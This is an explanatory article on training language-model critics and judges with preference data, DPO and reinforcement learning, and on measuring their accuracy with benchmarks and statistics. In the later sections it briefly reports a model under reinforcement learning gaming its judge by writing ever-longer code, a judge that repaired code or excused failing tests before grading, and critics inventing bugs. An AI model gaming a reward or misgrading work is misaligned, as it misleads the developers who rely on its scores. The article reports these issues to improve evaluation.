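# Training language model critics with direct preference methods and with reinforcement learning

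## What critic models are and how they can be trained

A critic is a language model that judges or critiques what another model has written. Developers use critics when there is too much text for people to check, or when its faults are too hard for people to find. They usually train critics on preference data, meaning records of which of two texts someone preferred.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a critic comparing two answers. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The critic writes that both answers are factually correct but that A is better structured because it sets out several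 connected causes, and it ends by choosing A. A human reviewer also favoured A, but because B had the history wrong.

The two texts being compared form an answer pair. The critic's written reasons are its critique, its final choice is its verdict, and the two together make a judgment. A critic whose output ends in a verdict is a judge. Some judges can also give a verdict on a single answer. Those trained by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* can mark it as correct or incorrect, or rate it from 1 to 5. Other critics write only a critique. In an example from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critic objects that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reward model returns only a single score, without reasons.

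### What critics are for

Early work aimed to help human raters, on the reasoning that checking a fault someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, and those who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built CriticGPT to do the same for code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without help 60% of the time.

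A critic can also supply the reward when another model is trained by reinforcement learning, which matters most where no simple program can check the answer. Xu and colleagues used their judges this way, and the resulting models did up to 14.1% better than models trained with a checker that only matched strings. Finally, a critic can choose which of a model's several answers to a prompt to keep. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the larger of their two judges scored nearly as high as a perfect selector.

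A critic used as a selector needs only to reach the right verdict, but one that assists a human rater needs to write true critiques. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead the rater into a mistake that he or she would otherwise have avoided. The critic in the French Revolution case would work well as a selector and rather badly as a rater's assistant.

"Critic" can mean either a model that judges text or a value model. Papers on reinforcement learning have long used it in the second sense. A value model reads an unfinished text and predicts how much reward the model writing it will go on to earn. This prediction serves as a baseline, because a reward of 10, the example in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is good or bad only in comparison with the expected reward. When Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *J1* that their method removes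 the need for a separate critic model, they mean a value model. The model they train is still a critic in the other sense, because it judges text.

A value model can look like a judge. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a value model that reasons in prose about a half-finished solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. But the score estimates the chance that one particular model will finish the problem correctly. GPT-5, a strong general model, estimated this chance poorly when it lacked information about that model, so skill at judging a text is not enough to predict what a particular model will write next.

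### Two kinds of preference data

The more common kind of preference data compares answers. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Someone training a judge can use the label to check whether its verdict is right, but the label contains no information about the critique.

Preferences between critiques compare what critics wrote about the same answer or pair of answers. McAleese and colleagues collected theirs by showing contractors several critiques of the same faulty program side by side and asking for ratings. The two kinds of preference can differ widely. In the French Revolution case, the critic's judgment was correct according to the answer label, but a person comparing critiques might well rank it below another judgment that also chose A but had noticed the problem with B.

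Preferences between answers are easily confused with preferences between critiques, partly because both come as pairs and partly because developers build one from the other. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) started with human preferences between answers. They had a language model write several judgments of each answer pair, then paired judgments that agreed with the human label, as preferred, with judgments that disagreed, as rejected. Nobody compared the judgments themselves, so the only human opinion in each pair is the original label. *FairJudge* (2026) instead takes the preferred judgment from a stronger teacher model and the rejected one from the judge being trained, so the preference depends on the assumption that the teacher judged better. Readers therefore need to know what was compared, and by whom, to interpret a claim that a critic "learned from preferences".

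### The common parts of training

Nearly every training recipe includes supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example outputs by raising the probability of each output, word by word, given its input. For a critic, the input is a prompt with one or two answers, and the output is a critique or judgment written by a person or a model.

Preferences need a further step, because "this one is better" is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden score r and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one item to the other:

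P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the first answer is preferred with probability 0.69. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 give the same result because only the difference matters. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if they chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second, so it is larger when the model gave their choice a lower probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as a useful approximation of human preferences. The same formula applies to critiques.

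A model that trains to maximize a score will drift from where it began, and some of the drift does harm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons to restrain it: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and an unrestrained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. The standard restraint uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. For each output, training subtracts from the reward a penalty of

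β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

The penalty is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the current model's outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and a judgment has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 0.23. That is small compared with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, but enough to discourage changes that don't increase the reward.

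### Three questions that sort the methods

Most methods for training critics can be distinguished by whether the critic trains on a fixed set of judgments or on fresh ones, whether it learns from bad judgments as well as good ones, and whether there is an explicit reward.

Offline training uses judgments that existed before training began. In online training, the current critic writes new judgments, a reward scores them, the critic updates, and the cycle repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the writing step at 60% of the computation in online methods. Offline training avoids that computation, but as the critic changes, the stored judgments look less and less like its own, and it trains less on the mistakes it now makes. In intermediate arrangements, the critic writes a new batch of judgments between rounds of training.

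Bad judgments are useful in training because a critic that sees only correct ones may learn their shared phrasing without learning which judgment fits which input. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and its mirror image are both correct judgments, for different inputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of judgments and widens the gap in probability between the preferred judgment and the rejected one. Reinforcement learning makes a judgment less likely when its reward falls below a baseline. PPO, the older of the two algorithms in common use, gets this baseline from a value model, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of samples.

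Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every judgment. This reward may come from a reward model trained on people's preferences between critiques, or from a simple rule, the verdict reward, which is 1 when the verdict matches the known label and 0 otherwise. DPO instead treats the ratio between the critic's probability for a judgment and the reference model's as an implicit reward, so reward modeling does not disappear completely, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

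| Method | Judgments used in training | Learns from bad judgments | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on written judgments | Fixed | No | None |
| Fine-tuning on the critic's own correct judgments | Fresh in each round | No, it discards them | None; the label acts as a filter |
| DPO | Usually fixed | Yes, as the rejected half of a pair | Implicit |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Fresh | Yes | Explicit, learned from preferences |
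| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Fresh | Yes | Explicit, from a rule |

The table does not include critics that return only a score, because they write no judgments. These critics learn from a fixed set of answer pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Preference-based and reinforcement-based training overlap, as the table shows. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is indirectly preference-based, because the reward model itself learned from preferences. Reinforcement learning on verdicts often takes its correct answers from preference labels; Whitehouse and colleagues used answer pairs constructed so that one answer was worse. Researchers also disagree about whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", while Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, call it "an offline RL approach".

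Two of the methods that *JURIST* (2026) applies to a judge of computer code are DPO on stored judgment pairs and GRPO on verdicts. These methods differ in both the source of the judgments and the form of the reward, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. Online DPO would separate these effects because it keeps DPO's loss but has the current model write fresh outputs.

### A short history

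In 2022 Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained critics by supervised fine-tuning on critiques that people had written. Others then found that they could prompt a capable model such as GPT-4 to act as a judge, though its verdicts depended on the order and length of the answers. In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family critic by reinforcement learning from human ratings of critiques, and later that year Ye and colleagues trained a judge of 7 billion parameters with DPO. Reinforcement learning on verdicts followed in 2025, for example in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter judges of Whitehouse and colleagues, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues described reinforcement learning on preference data as the mainstream approach. Older methods are still used. In late 2025 Xu and colleagues fine-tuned judges of 8 and 20 billion parameters on the judges' own correct judgments, because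 they considered reinforcement learning too expensive and too brittle for their 2.5 million examples. Most published comparisons between methods use open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger ones.

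## Measuring a critic's accuracy

A developer choosing between these methods needs to score the critics that each one produces. The developer can score verdicts by giving a critic pairs of answers in which the better one is known and counting how often the critic picks it. Critiques are harder to score, because two critics can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and perhaps only one of them has found the real fault.

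### One order or both

Single-order accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the better answer when it sees each pair once. Random guessing would score 50%. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so they get some verdicts right by luck. Position-consistent accuracy removes much of this luck. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the pair counts as correct only if the judge is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. A verdict flip is a pair on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

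A judge can score much higher when each answer pair is tested in one order than when it must be right in both. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1-Llama-8B, the smaller of the judges they trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, on the 12,700 answer pairs of PPE Correctness. It was right on 59.2% of pairs in one order and 58.4% in the other, but on only 39.1% in both. Its verdict flipped on 36.8% of pairs when the order changed. Each flip is right in exactly one order, so average single-order accuracy should equal the share right in both orders plus half the flips, or 57.5%. The published average is 58.8%, and the difference may come from outputs without a usable verdict. By either average, about a third of the judge's single-order score came from pairs on which it gave opposite verdicts.

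A judge can score about the same in both answer orders and still have position bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model for J1-Llama-8B, scored 54.7% and 54.1% in the two orders on PPE Correctness, yet its verdict flipped on 44.1% of pairs. If the better answer comes first about half the time, a bias toward the first answer helps as often as it hurts, so the totals match. On JudgeBench, a smaller test, the same model scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other. Testing only the first order would have made it look like a decent judge, although its position-consistent accuracy was 32.3%.

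A change in training can also move the two measures in opposite directions. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders, single-order accuracy on PPE Correctness fell by 0.8 points and position-consistent accuracy rose by 4.8 points.

Some judges score each answer separately, and the higher score wins. Presentation order can't affect such a judge, but equal scores produce a tie. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind on the same data. Its position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness was 53.8%, with ties on 9.4% of pairs. This isn't directly comparable with the 39.1% for the judge that compares answers, because the two figures have different chance levels. A judge unaffected by order would reach nearly 50% by giving random scores. With half credit for each tie, the separate-scoring judge gets 58.5%, almost exactly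 the average single-order accuracy of the judge that compares answers. It was more consistent, but no better at telling good answers from bad on this test. On JudgeBench, the same calculation puts it about four points ahead.

How often a judge gives two answers the same score depends partly on how the developer calculates the scores. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B, a general model, rate answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities such as truthfulness. When they used the whole numbers the model wrote, 14.7% of answer pairs tied. They then averaged the numbers 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 became 4.4. This eliminated the ties. When they let the model reason before scoring, 11.3% of pairs tied even with this averaging, because after reasoning the model usually put all its probability on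 a single number. Critics that write a critique before scoring will probably have the same problem.

### What the main tests contain

Tests for judges differ in what they ask and in who or what decided the right answer.

| Test | Contents | Source of the labels | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 answer pairs on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | The existing datasets it draws on | Single-order accuracy |
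| RewardBench 2 | Mostly one good answer among four; factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties | Varies by subset | Share of prompts with the good answer ranked first |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | One answer is correct and the other wrong | Position-consistent accuracy |
| RM-Bench | About 4,000 samples with subtle differences in content and distracting differences in style | Correct answers set against subtly wrong ones | Single-order accuracy |
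| PPE Preference | 10,200 pairs of answers from 20 models | People's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | Single-order accuracy |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 pairs of answers from four models | The answer checks of five existing benchmarks | Single-order accuracy |
| ProcessBench | Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which the critic must find the first wrong step | Human experts | A combined score, explained below |

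A critic's measured accuracy depends on where the labels come from. GPT-4o agreed with people's votes on 67.1% of the pairs in PPE Preference, but picked the correct answer on only 57.6% of those in PPE Correctness. Judges' scores are also closer together on PPE Preference. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without further training scored 65.9% on it, the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge 66.3% and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 68.0%. On PPE Correctness the same three scored 65.7%, 72.9% and 76.5%. The preference scores are probably close because people disagree about many of the pairs, which leaves any judge little room to improve. A developer who wants a critic to catch mistakes should therefore give more weight to tests with checkable answers.

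ProcessBench comes closest to testing a critique, because the critic has to locate an error. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the critic finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A critic that managed 80% on the faulty solutions but accepted only 40% of the correct ones would score 53%, below the ordinary average of 60%, so a critic gains little by finding fault with everything. In results reported by Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.9 on grade-school problems and 43.0 on the hardest competition set. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge scored lower on the grade-school problems, at 68.5, but higher on the competition set, at 58.1.

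In October 2025, Xu and colleagues also compared judges on three of the answer-pair tests. They fine-tuned FARE-8B and FARE-20B on the judges' own correct judgments. gpt-oss is a family of open models from OpenAI. The J1 scores are the ones Whitehouse and colleagues published.

| Judge | JudgeBench (both orders) | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 42.0 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
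| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 60.0 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 70.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, prompted | 59.7 | 80.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

GPT-5, prompted but not specially trained as a judge, scored far higher than every trained judge in the table. Stronger general models have come out since, so the best scores today are probably higher. Small trained judges can still score higher than general models in a narrow field. On When2Call, a test of software tool use, FARE-8B scored 80.3% and GPT-5 scored 75.8%.

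The tests rank the judges differently. GPT-5-nano scored six points higher than FARE-20B on PPE Correctness but nearly five points lower on JudgeBench, possibly because only the JudgeBench measure penalizes flips. The top scores on RM-Bench leave little room for improvement, with less than four points between gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5.

In 2026 results for RewardBench 2, Melikidze and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the leader at the time, with 83.9%. Their prompted Qwen3-235B judge averaged 74.4%, ranging from 93.1% on safety to 36.9% on precise instructions. The same model reached only 69.8% with whole-number scores instead of weighted ones, so published results for one model can evidently differ by several points even when the model is unchanged.

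### How much a small difference means

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, which makes many published differences on it hard to interpret. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a critic's measured accuracy and the accuracy it would have on an unlimited number of similar pairs. For a measured accuracy of 60% on 350 pairs, the standard error is 2.6 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

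J1-Llama-70B scored 60.0% on JudgeBench. EvalPlanner-Llama-70B, an earlier judge trained with DPO on the same answer pairs as J1, scored 56.6%. J1 judged 210 pairs correctly and EvalPlanner 198, a difference of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points, which is larger than the difference.

Two judges rarely make their mistakes independently, however, since the same pairs tend to be hard for both. A paired test takes advantage of this by using only the pairs on which exactly one judge was right. Suppose that J1 alone was right on 18 pairs and EvalPlanner alone on 6. Two equally good judges would split 24 disagreements at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that J1 is better. Now suppose that the split was 56 to 44. The totals would still be 210 and 198, but equally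 good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires each judge's verdict on each pair, so developers who publish those verdicts allow anyone to run the test.

A larger test helps too. On PPE Correctness, J1-Llama-70B scored 72.9% and EvalPlanner-Llama-70B scored 70.2%. This 2.7-point gap is smaller than the one on JudgeBench, but with 12,700 pairs the standard error of the difference is only about 0.6 points, even without a paired test. The real error is somewhat larger if many pairs share a question, because a judge tends to get all the pairs for a question right or all of them wrong. Still, PPE Correctness gives much better evidence than JudgeBench that J1 is the more accurate of the two.

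These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same reward model five times with different random seeds, and its scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points overall and 7.2 points on the subset about ties. When they repeated the training with one fixed seed, the overall standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. They treat a difference of less than 2 points on this test as noise. Even if a paired test shows convincingly that one trained judge is better than another, showing that its training method is better requires several runs of each method.

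Choosing a model by its score on a test also tends to inflate that score, because the test is no longer held out. Suppose a developer measures ten equally good versions of a judge on JudgeBench and keeps the highest scorer. If the errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 4 points too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest version. The versions share test items, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it is seldom zero.

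Whitehouse and colleagues chose their models by accuracy on RewardBench. They compared J1-Llama-70B with DeepSeek-R1 on six tests, and J1 scored higher only on RewardBench, by 93.3% to 90.6%. Lucky selection can hardly explain the whole 2.7-point lead, because RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs and the same calculation gives a bias of about 0.7 points. Selection may also have favoured versions that suited this test's mixture of chat and safety prompts. The training data probably helped too, since EvalPlanner learned from the same data and scored 93.8%. The other five tests are a fairer guide to how the two models compare.

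### Scoring the critique

In the French Revolution case, the critic would get full marks on a test of verdicts, although it overlooked the historical error in answer B. Recall and precision show part of what went wrong. Recall is the share of known faults that a critique finds, and precision is the share of the faults it claims that are real. The critic missed the one known fault, so its recall was zero. Its only complaint about B, that the answer was less well structured, seems fair, so its precision was perfect. The critic also gave a false assurance that B was factually correct, which neither measure counts because precision covers only claims of faults. Anyone who cares about false praise has to count it separately.

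Suppose a set of programs has a list of 20 known bugs. Critic X reports 24 bugs, of which 12 are on the list, so its recall is 60%. Someone then checks the other 12 and finds that 3 are real bugs missing from the list and 9 are not bugs. Precision is therefore 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Without that check, the 3 unlisted bugs would have been counted as false reports, and precision would have appeared to be 50%.

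Critic Y reports 40 bugs. Of these, 16 are on the list, 4 are real but unlisted and 20 are invented, so recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 50%. If a programmer needs 5 minutes to check each report, X requires 8 minutes of checking per real bug and Y requires 10. If Y finds everything X finds, its 5 additional bugs take another 80 minutes of checking, or 16 minutes each. That extra time would be worthwhile for pacemaker software but a nuisance for a weekend project. An invented bug does more harm when it misleads the programmer, which is the danger McAleese and colleagues warned about.

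In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports a similar trade-off in a different task. Their judge decided whether a programming task's tests matched its instructions. When the team showed the judge the correct solution and some worked examples, its recall rose from 78.7% to 87.2%, but its precision fell from 78.7% to 75.9%.

Measuring recall requires a list of known faults. Researchers can insert faults into sound answers, which makes the list reliable, but inserted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. They can also have experts search real answers, but this is expensive and usually misses some faults. With either method, someone has to decide whether a complaint such as "the loop may run too long" refers to a fault on the list. Lenient matching can raise recall considerably, so the same matching rule should apply to every critic being compared.

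Precision and recall give the same weight to a misspelt variable name and a security hole. Human ratings can correct for this, because a rater can judge whether a critique concentrates on what matters. McAleese and colleagues collected such ratings to train CriticGPT. But a rater who hasn't noticed a fault will not mark a critique down for missing it, and a confident, detailed critique may appeal more than a short, accurate one. *The Verification Horizon* describes a similar problem among people grading web pages, who tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but did not work properly. A structured checklist reduced this tendency and made the graders agree more often. Giving raters of critiques the list of known faults would probably help in the same way.

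Another measure is whether the critique improves the answer. A model revises its answer after reading the critique, and a reliable check grades the result. These revisions must be compared with ones made without a critique, because a second attempt may do better anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct at first. Revision without a critique fixes 8 wrong answers and breaks 4 right ones, leaving 54 correct. Revision with the critique fixes 15 and breaks 5, leaving 60. The critique therefore adds 6 correct answers, although a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 10. The result also depends on which model revises. A strong model may fix the answer after a vague hint, while a weak one may fail even with an exact diagnosis, so critics are comparable only when the same model revises for all of them.

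### Accuracy and usefulness

A critic that scores higher on a benchmark may still be worse at its intended task. Melikidze and colleagues needed a critic to label answer pairs for fine-tuning other models. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, while their prompted Qwen3-235B judge scored 74.4%. But when they used Skywork-Reward-V2's scores as labels, the fine-tuned models were significantly worse, and they chose the prompted judge. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because they report the result in a single sentence about early experiments, without figures, and say elsewhere that RewardBench 2 correlates highly with the performance of fine-tuned models.

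The same paper reports fuller data on how to choose the answers to pair. One method uses no critic. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Models fine-tuned by DPO on these pairs gained 13.7 points on average over four tests, more than with any other method in the comparison. Yet a reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 points for randomly chosen pairs. Ranking the datasets by RewardBench 2 would have put the best one for DPO last. The fine-tuning advantage did not carry over to two other algorithms for learning from preferences.

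*The Verification Horizon* examines the accuracy of judges of large programming projects. The Qwen Team took 104 tasks in which a model must write a complete software project from a description, and collected up to four attempts at each from several models. Every project already had a test suite, and the team used the share of tests that an attempt passed as the measure of its true quality. Without access to these results, the judge inspected the code, ran its own tests and gave an overall score.

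The team then measured the judge in four ways. Best-pick accuracy is the share of tasks on which the judge's highest-scored attempt was the best. Regret is the gap in quality between the best attempt and the one the judge picked. If the attempts pass 80%, 78%, 40% and 10% of the tests, picking the second-best gives a regret of 2 points and picking the worst gives 70, although both count equally as errors in best-pick accuracy. Kendall's τ is an average over all pairs of attempts that differ in quality, where a pair counts as +1 if the judge orders it correctly, −1 if it orders it wrongly and 0 if it scores the two equally. It is closely related to verdict accuracy, so a τ of 0.58 means that the judge ordered 79% of pairs correctly, with half credit for ties. Filtering quality is the average true quality of the attempts that the judge scored at or above a threshold.

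Which of these matters depends on the use. If a developer has plenty of answers and wants to keep good ones for fine-tuning, the judge must rarely let a bad answer through, but losing some good ones does little harm. If there are few answers, losing good ones does real harm too. Reinforcement learning needs scores that order answers correctly over the whole range of quality and differ enough to be informative. If a judge gives every answer in a GRPO group the same low score, the answers may all be flawed, but no score differs from the group average, so the model learns nothing from them.

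The team compared four general models as judges, all with the same prompt.

| Judge | Best-pick accuracy | Kendall's τ | Average quality of attempts scored 8 or more | Attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.615 | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.611 | 118 |

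Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at picking and ordering attempts, but slightly worse at filtering them. The difference in filtering may be noise, since it is 1.6 percentage points on little more than a hundred attempts each and disappears when the threshold rises from 8 to 9. It is safer to conclude that a large advantage in ordering brought no visible advantage in filtering. Small differences in the other columns are also uncertain, because with 104 tasks the standard error of best-pick accuracy is more than 4 points, and Qwen 3.7 Plus's score varied by about 10 points in either direction between runs.

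The prompt mattered too, though less than the choice of model. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, successive improvements to the instructions raised best-pick accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%. With early versions, the judge often read the code without running it, and sometimes it repaired the code before grading it or excused failed tests. A still more detailed set of rules lowered accuracy to 59.6%. A poor prompt can therefore make a comparison between a trained judge and a prompted one unfair.

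Another experiment from the Qwen Team tested how well two judges rank whole models and how well they compare single answers, using the work of eight models on 671 web-development tasks. Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models more as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.905 against 0.810 for Qwen3.7-Plus. But it agreed with people less often on individual comparisons between two answers, at 34 to 36% against 40 to 41%. Both ranges are below the 50% expected from random choice, which suggests that ties counted as disagreements. A judge's errors can largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so a judge may be good enough for a leaderboard but too unreliable to choose between two answers. With only eight models, though, a few changes in rank account for the difference between the two correlations.

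The most direct check is to use the critic for its intended job and measure the outcome. The Qwen Team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 attempts that a judge had scored 8 or more, and another copy on the same number chosen at random. The model trained on the filtered attempts reached a final score of 23.5 on a test of writing whole projects, compared with 21.6 for the random sample and 11.4 before fine-tuning. Training on all 19,050 attempts, without a judge, reached 24.8 but took more steps. The judge's selection was therefore more useful when the amount of training data was fixed than when the developer could train on everything.

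During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit its judge's errors. When the Qwen Team rewarded a model for web pages that a judge graded from screenshots and source code, the model learned to write increasingly long code, which raised its grades without improving the pages. A judge that operated the pages in a browser avoided this problem, and the model trained with it did better on held-out tasks. The answers in RewardBench and JudgeBench come from models that never trained against the judge being tested, so accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't measure this weakness. A developer using a critic as a reward has to keep checking its verdicts on new answers throughout training.

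## Turning preference data into training examples

The label on an answer pair shows which answer is better but not why. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the task is to find the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimeters and a base area of 16 square decimeters. Both answers divide 96 by 16, but answer 1 gets 6 and answer 2 gets 5. The label is "answer 1", with no note that answer 2 got the division wrong. A critic has to learn to write that explanation.

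According to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, datasets labeled by people usually contain only the verdict because critiques are expensive for people to write. Developers therefore have a model write the critiques and use the label to sort them by whether they reach the right verdict. They first need answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and then judgments of those pairs, some with the right verdict and some with the wrong one.

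### Answer pairs with a known label

Human comparisons work for any prompt, including one that asks for a poem. Ye and colleagues had about 120,000 labeled pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One annotator chose the better answer in each pair, and another checked the choice. These labels are slow to collect, and for code and mathematics they require experts. They also go out of date, because newer models make different mistakes from the ones in the stored answers.

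Human labels are noisy too, particularly when two answers are close. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, people rate each answer on five qualities. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) turned these ratings into labels using a weighted sum whose weights include 0.8 for correctness and −0.4 for verbosity. If two answers' ratings differ only by one point for verbosity, the more verbose answer is labeled worse. A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it makes a sound judgment the rejected example and an unsound judgment the preferred one.

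A program can supply the label when a question has a known result. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had Mixtral, an open model, write several solutions to each MATH problem. Solutions with the right final result became the better answers, and the others became the worse ones. These pairs contain mistakes that a model really makes, and because one model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is better. But the program checks only the result, so a solution with two errors that cancel out still counts as correct, and a critique pointing out those errors may end up among the rejected examples. A judge can also reach the right verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing results, without locating the faulty step.

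Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For these, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues found a way to produce a worse answer without human comparisons. A model answers the original instruction, then writes a closely related but not equivalent instruction and a good answer to it. This second answer serves as the worse answer to the original instruction. For example, if the original instruction is to describe the main causes of the French Revolution, the altered one might be to describe its main consequences, and a fluent, accurate essay on the consequences becomes the worse answer.

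Another way to create the worse answer in a pair is to ask the model for a bad one. A judge trained on those pairs scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained using altered instructions and 75.4% before training. Deliberately bad answers are probably too easy to recognize.

For EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues used 17,588 altered-instruction pairs with prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT) and 4,141 pairs of checked solutions to problems from MATH. Whitehouse and colleagues reused this data for J1 and give the sizes as 17,000 and 5,000.

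Altering the instruction does not guarantee a worse answer. If the new instruction asks for "the chief reasons" for the revolution instead of its "main causes", the second answer may be just as good, which makes the label arbitrary. If the new instruction differs too much from the original, the judge can choose by topic alone. Even when the change is about right, the worse answer's fault is usually that it doesn't address the original request, so the judge learns little from these pairs about catching a false date or a bad inference.

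The two answers also come from different prompts. The model has already seen the better answer when it writes the worse one, which may affect the worse answer's length or tone. A developer can check for such cues by training a small classifier to pick the better answer without seeing the original instruction. Without that instruction, an essay on consequences is not a bad essay, so if the classifier does much better than chance, the pairs probably contain a cue that the judge could learn too.

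Ye and colleagues showed how easily this happens by planting a cue. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct answers to mathematics problems in everyday language and wrong ones in formal language. When every training pair had this cue, all their models reached over 99% accuracy on the training data. They then tested the models on pairs with the styles reversed. When more than about a fifth of the training pairs had the cue, judges trained to give only a verdict did significantly worse on this test than judges that also wrote a critique.

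A program can also insert an error into a sound answer, for example by changing a number in a calculation or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in code. The exact location of the error is then known, which is useful for training critics that write only critiques. But some changes have no effect, as when the values being compared are never equal. The edit can also make the answer inconsistent. Suppose a solution contains the steps 2000 − 1050 = 950 and 950 ÷ 2 = 475, and a program changes the first result to 850. The next line still starts from 950, so a judge can find the error just by noticing the mismatch. Having a model rewrite everything after the edit removes the mismatch, but the model may also correct the error. People can insert subtler errors, as contractors did when they put bugs into programs for CriticGPT, but this costs much more.

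The best source of preference pairs depends on what the critic will judge. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on judgments of answer pairs from several sources and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. Human-labeled safety pairs raised the safety score from 69.2% to 87.0% but lowered the score on hard chat prompts from 58.9% to 55.4%. Checked solutions to school mathematics problems raised the reasoning score from 78.5% to 83.0% and left the hard chat score unchanged. Altered-instruction pairs built on reasoning prompts raised the hard chat score to 70.6%.

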